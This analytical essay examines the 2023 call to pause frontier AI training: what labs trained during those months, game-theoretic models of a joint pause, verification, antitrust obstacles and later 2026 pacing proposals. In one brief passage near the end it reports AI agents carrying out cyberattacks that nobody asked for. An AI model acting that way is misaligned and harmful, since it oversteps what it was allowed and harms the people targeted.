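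In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

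An American official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek-V2's low training compute is compatible with either account, because a developer can save compute by training on a stronger model's answers or by designing a more efficient model.

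The disagreement is about what would happen during a pause to s, the speed of Chinese developers as a fraction of their present speed. If the two people are right, Chinese developers could keep close to their present speed without new American models to learn from. They would start three months behind and could be as much as three months ahead after a six-month pause. If Washington is right, they would slow down as they ran out of better answers to copy. At half their present speed they would only catch up by the end of the pause, and at a quarter they would still be a month and a half behind.

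American officials who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have less reason than most to fear that China would race ahead during a pause. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. But a pause would not slow Chinese developers immediately, because American companies would still be selling their existing models. A Chinese developer three months behind could copy those better models until it caught up.

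## What the developers did in the six months and after

No leading developer paused between 22 March and 22 September 2023, the six months that FLI counted from the date on its letter. But few of the models released in that time would have broken the proposed limit, because companies had trained most of them before the letter or on a much smaller scale than GPT-4. Google was the only company that publicly acknowledged a very large training run during those months.

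### Google and OpenAI

On 10 May, seven weeks after the date on the letter, Google released PaLM 2 and put it into more than 25 products and features (Google, 2023). At the company's annual developer conference that day, Sundar Pichai said that another model, Gemini, was "still in training" but already had abilities that earlier models lacked. Axios' *Google debuts latest AI model, updated chatbot, Pixel devices* (2023) reported that Google also planned to place advertisements among AI-written search results. FLI's pause would not have covered PaLM 2 or the search results, but it probably would have covered Gemini.

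Google never published the dates of Gemini's training run. At the end of May, AIwire (2023) reported that the company would not say whether it was using its newest chip to train the model. *Compute-intensive models*, a data table from Epoch AI, dates the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to 6 December 2023. The public could first use it in February 2024.

Altman said in April and May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and the company's later announcements support him. On 28 May 2024, eight months after a six-month pause would have ended, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) noted that the news followed several departures, and complaints from employees that long-term safety work was not getting the resources OpenAI had promised.

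Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, quoted Altman as saying that AI was at "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". He expected to improve models in other ways, and the cost of training GPT-4 may have influenced him.

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and stronger model with knowledge of events up to April of that year. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about the same as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's list includes GPT-4 Turbo but is supposed to exclude new versions of models already on it, so its researchers evidently think OpenAI trained the model from scratch. If they are right, much of that run probably took place during the six months. Altman's statement about GPT-5 could be true even if OpenAI was training another model of GPT-4's size.

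### Anthropic, Meta and the newcomers

In early April 2023, the news site TechCrunch obtained a document that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to raise $5 billion over two years, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). It planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model called Claude-Next, which was meant to be ten times as powerful as any existing AI. In the document, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company that believes this has a strong reason not to fall behind, even if it worries about safety.

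The document estimated that Claude-Next would need about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which TechCrunch described as far beyond any existing model. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had already used twice as many.

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024. About a year after the letter, in late March 2024, Claude 3 Opus, the largest version, overtook OpenAI's best model on Chatbot Arena.

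Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023. Much of that work fell within the six months, but the model was far too small for the proposed pause to cover.

Several newcomers were also training models. Amazon announced its Titan models in April 2023. Inflection, Reid Hoffman's start-up, reported that November that it had used 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Inflection-2. Mistral, a French company founded in April 2023, released a model on roughly the same scale in February 2024.

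The table compares these models with GPT-4, using Epoch AI's estimates where it has them. Where a company gave no training dates, the last column is inferred from the model's release date and how recent its knowledge was.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute, GPT-4 = 1 | Trained during the six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | Probably under 0.5 | Mostly before |
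| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | Probably under 0.5 | Possibly in part |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | 0.04 | In part |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 1.0 | Probably |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | November 2023 | 0.5 | Possibly in part |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 2.4 | Very probably, at least in part |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | February 2024 | 0.5 | Probably not |
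| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 0.8 | Possibly in part |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 1.8 | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 1.8 | No |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 1.4 | No |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 22 | No |

Some of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o from their test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models whose compute it knew. Claude 3 Opus could therefore easily have used more compute than GPT-4. The method also tends to overstate the compute of later models, because better algorithms raise their scores, so GPT-4o may have used less than estimated.

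Which model first went clearly beyond GPT-4 depends on the measure. Gemini Ultra surpassed it in compute at the end of 2023, while Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's own GPT-4 Turbo surpassed it in users' votes. No model used more than ten times GPT-4's compute until Grok-3, which came out almost two years after the letter and was the first in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### Which runs a pause would have stopped

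Gemini Ultra is the strongest candidate. If Google was already training it on 22 March, a six-month pause would have delayed the December announcement to about June 2024. If training started only at the beginning of May, the delay would have been less than five months, because Google could have started on 22 September.

If the limit had been set exactly at GPT-4's estimated compute, Google could have completed about 42 percent of the Gemini run (2.1 ÷ 5.0) before it had to stop. Google did not know how much compute GPT-4 had used, so it might have argued in good faith that Gemini was within the limit until OpenAI disclosed the figure.

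GPT-4 Turbo is harder to classify because its estimated compute is far too close to GPT-4's to tell whether a compute limit would have allowed the run. It would have broken the letter's ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, but OpenAI could have known that only after training and testing it. Claude 3 Opus raises the same problem. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, it surpassed GPT-4 with less compute, so a compute limit would have allowed Anthropic to train it.

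A pause that everyone obeyed would therefore have stopped one very large training run, Gemini Ultra's, and perhaps one or two borderline ones. FLI's supporters can point out that this still matters, since Gemini Ultra was the largest known model for more than a year. But a pause would not have delayed a much larger successor to GPT-4, because nobody is known to have been training one.

### An uneven burden

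The pause would have hindered Google, which was behind, much more than OpenAI, which was ahead. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI could have promised not to train a larger model for six months and kept the promise without changing its plans much. This considerably changes the argument about rival companies, because critics had usually imagined a careful leader that would stop and lose its place.

Pichai had more to lose than Altman from pausing alone, so his objection was a good one from Google's point of view, and better than the same objection would have been from Altman. When he raised it on Hard Fork, Google was either already training Gemini or about to start. If Google alone had stopped for six months, Gemini Ultra, which was meant to compete with the best models, would have come out after Claude 3 and probably after GPT-4o.

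This both helps and hurts FLI's case. FLI can ask why Altman did not accept a pause that would have required him to give up so little. He might have answered that a public promise would set a precedent or put GPT-4 Turbo in doubt, but neither reason depends on a rival taking the lead. However, a joint pause would also have protected OpenAI's lead by holding back its nearest challenger. FLI had warned against concentrating power in a few companies, yet it set its limit at the level of the leading company's latest product, which could have concentrated power for a while.

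The developers' record also weakens the claim that the pause would have helped China by stopping America's most advanced work. Under a pause, OpenAI would have continued much as it did. The delay to Gemini might have mattered to Google's shareholders, but China would still have had to compete with GPT-4.

### Musk and xAI

Elon Musk started an AI company around the time he signed the letter. In April 2023 Meyer wrote that Musk, "fresh from signing" it, had reportedly incorporated a firm called X.AI. Musk told Fox News that he planned a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT. He formally launched the company, now known as xAI, on 12 July. Two days later he called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

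On the day xAI launched, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way", as NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* reported. The letter's most famous signatory was making the replaceability objection. Other people were going to build the technology anyway, so he preferred to build it himself. Many founders of AI companies have reasoned this way, and each new company makes the argument a little more convincing to the next founder.

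OpenAI gave a less generous explanation in a court filing after Musk sued it. OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had quietly incorporated xAI in Nevada days before backing the pause, then spent months recruiting researchers by promising a rival to OpenAI. It argued that the effect of the pause would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

This allegation is partly sound. xAI had no model near GPT-4's level, so the pause would have restricted the companies ahead of it and not xAI. But OpenAI made the allegation as Musk's opponent in a lawsuit, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 statement that GPT-5 was at least six months from starting training.

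Sources also disagree about whether Musk signed the letter before or after he incorporated xAI. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed his plans when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signers. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running report of the trial, puts his signature shortly before the incorporation, while OpenAI's filing puts it after. Press reports in April 2023 cited a Nevada filing dated 9 March, which supports OpenAI's version. However, FLI had been approaching people privately before it published the letter, and the date Musk signed is not public.

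Whatever the order of events, Musk must have been considering an AI company at about the time he called for others to stop, and he did not say so. That supports the suspicion, which Hoffman had voiced in general terms, that some signers wanted time to catch up, but it does not prove that Musk signed for that reason. He had warned about AI for years, and he later said he never expected anyone to agree to the pause. If that is true, he cannot have been counting on a pause to help xAI, though he made the remark after it was clear that nobody would pause.

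Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers in Musk's case against OpenAI that the trial was not about AI safety. When Musk's counsel insisted that the risk of extinction was real, she replied that it was "ironic that your client is developing the same technology", according to Piedmont Exedra. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and she dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide why Musk had signed the open letter three years earlier.

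Even with a pause, Musk could not have caught up by September 2023. xAI's first model, Grok-1, appeared that November and was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own tests. The company did not pass GPT-4 in training compute until Grok-2, 17 months after the letter. According to OpenAI's filing, xAI then built a computing centre with 100,000 advanced chips in three months. xAI used that many to train Grok-3. So a newcomer with enough money could go from nothing to the largest known training run in about two years, but not in six months.

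### How far the episode tests the objection

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google that spring to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", a remark Mollman quoted from an NPR interview. The events of 2023 cannot show whether Hinton was right, because no developer paused.

The best indirect evidence of how much rivals would have gained from a pause is how long they took to match GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra almost nine months after GPT-4's release, and Anthropic released Claude 3 after nearly twelve. At a steady pace, Google would have closed about two thirds of the gap in six months, and Anthropic about half. If OpenAI had paused alone, it would probably still have had the best model in September 2023, with Google and Anthropic not far behind.

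The futility claim therefore looks wrong over six months but fairly accurate over one to two years. By the end of July 2024, at least seven companies besides OpenAI had trained models with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more. One of them, Mistral, did not exist when FLI published the letter.

OpenAI also came close to testing part of the proposal unintentionally. It finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and did not announce the start of its next frontier model until May 2024. Google and Anthropic caught up during those 21 months or so, but OpenAI remained one of the leaders because it kept improving models of roughly GPT-4's size and selling them to a growing number of customers. FLI's proposal would have allowed OpenAI to continue this kind of work while it held back from larger training runs.

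The comparison has limits, because a real pause would have changed how rivals and investors behaved. Google might have hurried if it had known that OpenAI had to stop. Investors might have given Anthropic more money, or taken the pause as a sign of new regulation and given it less. Google and Anthropic had also made some of their plans before the letter, so the dates when they caught up do not show how they would have responded to a pause.

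Google and Anthropic were the first companies to match GPT-4. Even if they could have quickly replaced OpenAI during a pause, that would not show that the pause would have done harm, unless they were more reckless than OpenAI.

### What the companies promised instead

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect the files that contain a trained model from theft. Most of these commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4.

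The companies had thus accepted roughly the threshold that FLI set in March, but with much lighter duties for models above it. They could train any model as long as they tested it before release. No one could fine a company for breaking its commitments, and xAI, which Musk had launched nine days earlier, had made none. Aguirre told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task". In a statement that FLI published that September, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that no major company had committed to being open about its training data.

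Anthropic went further on 19 September, three days before the six months ran out, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first of the company safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, a promise it loosened in 2026. OpenAI followed with a draft framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its own in May 2024.

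FLI wanted companies to stop first and write safety rules during the pause, whereas these frameworks let companies continue until a test gives them a reason to stop. Aguirre objected that even companies that took safety seriously were "aggressively experimenting until their experiments become manifestly dangerous", and would only then consider a pause. One advantage of the companies' approach is that nobody has to guess in advance which model will be dangerous. But it works only if the tests detect the danger in time and the company then keeps its promise to stop while its competitors carry on.

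### FLI's verdict after a year

In March 2024 Aguirre wrote that the companies had admitted the danger but had not paused. "If anything they have sped up," he added, citing their vast investments in infrastructure for larger models.

Aguirre was right about the investment and the number of competitors. In March 2023, only OpenAI had trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a year later at least five other companies had reached that scale. But the largest training runs grew more slowly than usual. Gemini Ultra used about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, and no known model had surpassed it by the letter's anniversary. That was well below the usual four- to fivefold yearly growth. The investments that worried Aguirre produced much larger models only later.

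The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not regard the letter as a failure. Its newsletter *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) described "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum" in addressing the risks.

Reid Hoffman told Axios that the letter's authors had undermined their credibility with AI developers, the people they needed to persuade, and he thought the damage would last. Mollman reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" and thought debating human extinction was an absurd use of the public's time. Because Gomez rejected the whole subject, a more modest letter about extinction would probably not have won him over either.

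Hoffman was giving his own impression, and the companies' behaviour only partly supports it. Altman and Hassabis still signed the extinction statement two months later, though a different organisation had written it. Musk's signature probably harmed the letter's reputation more than the request did. It brought FLI most of its headlines in March 2023, and three years later OpenAI's lawyer used it in court to question Musk's sincerity.

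## Could the developers have agreed to stop together?

Pichai, Hassabis and Tegmark agreed that no company could usefully stop alone, but they disagreed about whether the companies could have stopped together. That question is central to much of the dispute, because a joint pause would leave no rival free to take over the work. The answer depends on what a company would gain by continuing while the others stopped, and on how much it trusts them to stop.

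### A game with two developers

In a simple model, two equally strong developers must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, each gets 4 points, which stand for everything it values, including profit, influence and survival. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that pauses alone gets 0. These numbers are arbitrary, and the outcome depends on a fourth, the points a developer gets for racing while the other pauses.

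| A developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although both could have had 4 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still does better by racing.

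If racing alone is worth 3, the best response to a pause is to pause, and the best response to racing is to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is better when

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > 2/3. The necessary trust rises with the reward for racing alone. If racing alone is worth 3.5, *p* has to exceed 80%, and if it is worth 4 or more, no amount of trust is enough.

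Critics of the FLI letter assumed either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with too little trust. Schmidt and Castro thought whoever carried on would gain an advantage, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Pichai asked what others would do and Hassabis asked who would monitor them, and these questions fit a stag hunt just as well. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, blames low trust for the letter's failure, because no lab "could be confident that the others would follow". Low trust cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in those six months and so had little to lose by promising not to.

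Tegmark's claim that nobody wins the race implies a much lower reward for racing alone. In the most extreme version of the claim, everyone fares equally badly if anyone races, so a developer loses nothing by pausing and hardly needs to trust its rival. A milder version makes the situation a stag hunt.

Tegmark also reported that company leaders privately wanted a pause. This is weaker evidence for a stag hunt than it seems, because players prefer a joint pause to a joint race in a prisoner's dilemma too. The two games differ in whether an executive who saw a rival stop would also stop. Tegmark's remark that many companies hoped to gain enough power to halt everyone behind them suggests that some would not.

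Executives may also overrate their own companies. Felstead points out that if each lab believes it is more careful than its competitors, each concludes that it should keep going. Dario Amodei holds a version of this belief. He thinks Anthropic can draw other companies towards safer practices, and that this works better when Anthropic leads. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The more firmly a company believes it is more careful than its rivals, the more it values being the only one to race, even if it doesn't care about profit.

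### What verification changes

Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose racing while a rival pauses is worth 5, and an ordinary race is worth 2 to each developer. Suppose also that a pausing developer has a chance *d* of detecting a rival's secret training run early enough to resume and restore the ordinary race. Cheating on a pausing rival is then worth 5 − 3*d* on average, and pausing while a rival cheats is worth 2*d* instead of 0.

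| Chance of catching a cheat early (*d*) | Cheating on a pausing rival pays | Pausing while a rival cheats pays | Pausing is better if the rival's chance of pausing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0.7 | No chance is high enough |
| 1/2 | 3.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 3/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 9/10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11% |

Verification therefore does not have to be perfect. Once the chance of detection exceeds one in three, a developer no longer gains by cheating on a rival that is certain to pause, and the trust developers need in each other falls quickly as that chance rises further. A training run on GPT-4's scale also takes months, which gives inspectors several opportunities to find it. If they had a one-in-three chance of noticing the run in any given month, they would find it within three months about 70% of the time.

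Tegmark told Albergotti in 2023 that inspectors could start with AI chips, which he compared to the plutonium and enriched uranium that governments control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The data centres that hold the chips use megawatts of power and are visible from space. He also saw that this kind of control could fail with smaller models that run on ordinary computers. When asked about them, he compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase.

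A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it draws, but not what its chips are computing. In 2023, FLI wanted to stop large training runs while letting companies serve customers on the same kinds of chips, so checking the pause would have required information from inside the companies.

In March 2023 there was almost no way to check that every lab had paused. The United States did not require companies to report large training runs, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not worked out how to verify a pause. The labs could have begun with public promises and spot checks, but they would have had to design the checks during the six-month pause itself.

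The most important change since then began in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting teams of outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called hosting them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators had started work by November.

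Anthropic has also published figures on the share of its AI research that AI systems now do, how well it oversees their actions and how it divides its computing power. The division of computing power is the most useful of these for a pause, because it gives information that satellites cannot provide. The figures are Anthropic's own, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan for the outside evaluators to monitor them.

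*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early assessment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival would therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without examining that evidence itself.

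This is less of a problem for a pause than for a study of research speed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but the question of whether a very large training run is under way usually has a yes-or-no answer. An evaluator could report that answer without revealing how the company trains its models. But evaluators with access only to Anthropic could not tell it what Google is doing, so every developer in the agreement would need to admit evaluators.

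### How many parties, and under what law

It is harder for many developers to trust each other enough to pause than it is for two. Suppose one developer that races is enough to spoil a pause, and each of a developer's rivals pauses independently with the same probability. If racing alone is worth 3, that probability must exceed 67% for a developer with one rival to pause, 87% with three rivals, and 94% with seven.

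2023 was a better time for an agreement than 2024. FLI was addressing perhaps four companies, and by the end of July 2024 at least eight had trained models using at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Judging by the number of companies alone is too pessimistic, because companies watch each other and a pause by the leader might encourage the rest. But an agreement among four is easier to negotiate and check than one among eight, particularly when some of the eight are in other countries.

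A law that penalizes racing can replace much of the missing trust. If racing alone is worth 5 points, a penalty of more than 1 point makes racing worse than pausing when the rival pauses. A penalty of more than 2 points makes racing worse even when the rival races, because it is then worth less than the 0 points a lone pauser gets. A government would still have to detect violations, and if it caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

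The United States does not yet have such a law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives, including Pichai, Amodei, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that frontier developers should monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, employ an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

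The accord could help rivals trust each other, because it gives them a place to meet and a shared expectation of outside audits. But it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In the two-developer game, a moral duty changes the result only if the developers value it more than the point they gain by cheating.

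### Whether the agreement would be legal

American companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which include agreements between competitors to limit competition. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they hold some kinds illegal without considering any justification. An agreement to restrict output is a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

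Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how the agreement is designed. He starts from a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities and stops work if the model fails. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. They all resume once the danger is under control.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
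|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have made no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failure still restricts another lab's output |
| The labs sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court may condemn it without considering its purpose |

Commitments, duties to notify rivals, checks and penalties for defection would make a joint pause trustworthy. They would also create evidence of its terms, which would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

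A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic risks from AI more sympathetically. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

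Antitrust law was an obstacle to part of what FLI wanted in 2023. A lab that paused by itself after reading the letter would have run little legal risk, but labs that made a detailed agreement with each other would have run much more. FLI's fallback, a government moratorium, largely avoids the problem, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

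Nine days after Amodei published his September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust suit accusing the four companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit doesn't prove they had an agreement, but it makes a cautious lawyer's warning about antitrust risk easier to believe.

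AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

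The two requests are consistent, since a company that wants to slow down needs either a law that compels everyone or permission to make an agreement. Ferguson's suspicion is still reasonable, because a broad exemption could protect the leading companies from newcomers as well as from each other. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse and suggest another way to organise safety talks.

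People also disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption at all. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked several contributors this question and suggested, as one possible answer, that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Felstead would prefer a narrower measure to a general exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and he wants the new guidance to explain when courts should weigh the merits of a joint pause.

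### Anthropic's move to a conditional commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, whether or not its competitors stopped too. This came closer than any other company's policy to a rejection of the replaceability objection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, accepting in practice that a company should not bind itself to stop while others continue.

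The company's Anthropic Institute gave similar reasoning in an essay that Felstead discussed that June. It argued that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Critics had made the same futility and harm claims against FLI three years earlier.

In the same essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges.

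A conditional commitment is a better basis for a joint pause than a refusal, since two companies that each promise to stop if the other does are close to an agreement. But Anthropic's condition is hard to meet, because Chinese developers are probably near enough to the frontier to count. Their best models were about three months behind in December 2026. A pause on these terms may therefore need Beijing's consent, and without that consent Anthropic would not have to stop.

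Outsiders cannot easily test a company's promise to stop if its rivals do until those rivals stop. AP (2026) reported in November, citing METR's assessment, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That pace is hard to square with its calls to slow down, but a company that sincerely intended to stop once its rivals did would also keep racing until then. Admitting outside evaluators is better evidence of intent, because it exposes the company to scrutiny before its rivals have promised anything.

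In his September essay, Amodei asked for less than a pause. He wanted developers to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan begins with the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could introduce alone. Companies in democracies would then agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, though he thought they would need government support to do so. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

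He said the change was because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Altman and Musk were also in favour, so the heads of three leading developers were now willing to endorse a shared slowdown in public.

Amodei did not concede that FLI had been right. He thought a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This objection would have applied even if every lab had stopped. It also means that the best time to reach an agreement may not be the best time to use one. There were fewer developers to persuade in 2023, but in 2026 researchers had better ways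 to check on them and more revealing models to study.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He accepted the China objection to a pause but tried to answer it for a slowdown. His position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if others verifiably did. Perhaps he doubts that others ever will, but he also thinks a pause would sacrifice large benefits.

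His answer for American rivals was a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. Like the licences Altman proposed in 2023, such a law would bind every company at once. He also retained one unilateral promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He named no test for reaching that belief, so it would be hard to hold him to the promise.

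### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers could define a shared limit using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model gives the words that actually come next an average probability of one in ten, using the geometric mean, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity for every lab's models.

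Each lab would individually adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This may carry less legal risk than a signed agreement, though a court could still infer an agreement if rivals coordinated their promises.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved.

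Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them calling this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." Taken literally, it rejects the replaceability objection, because OpenAI would refuse to build such a system even if a rival was about to. The evolving limits, by contrast, are a proposal for the whole industry, and inviting others to adopt them does not oblige OpenAI to stop by itself.

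Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's figures on pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures. Labs rarely release such data. By exchanging it, the two companies gave each other some way to judge how fast the other was moving, which a joint pause would require on a larger scale.

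But Kaplan thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Loss measures only the pretraining stage, so a lab could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

Better methods would have weakened FLI's compute threshold too, but outsiders could have checked it more easily, because chips and electricity are more visible than a model's loss. Kaplan accepted the aim of shared measures but questioned this one. Altman, by contrast, had complained in 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance but had not proposed a different threshold for a pause.

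### Talks between the United States and China

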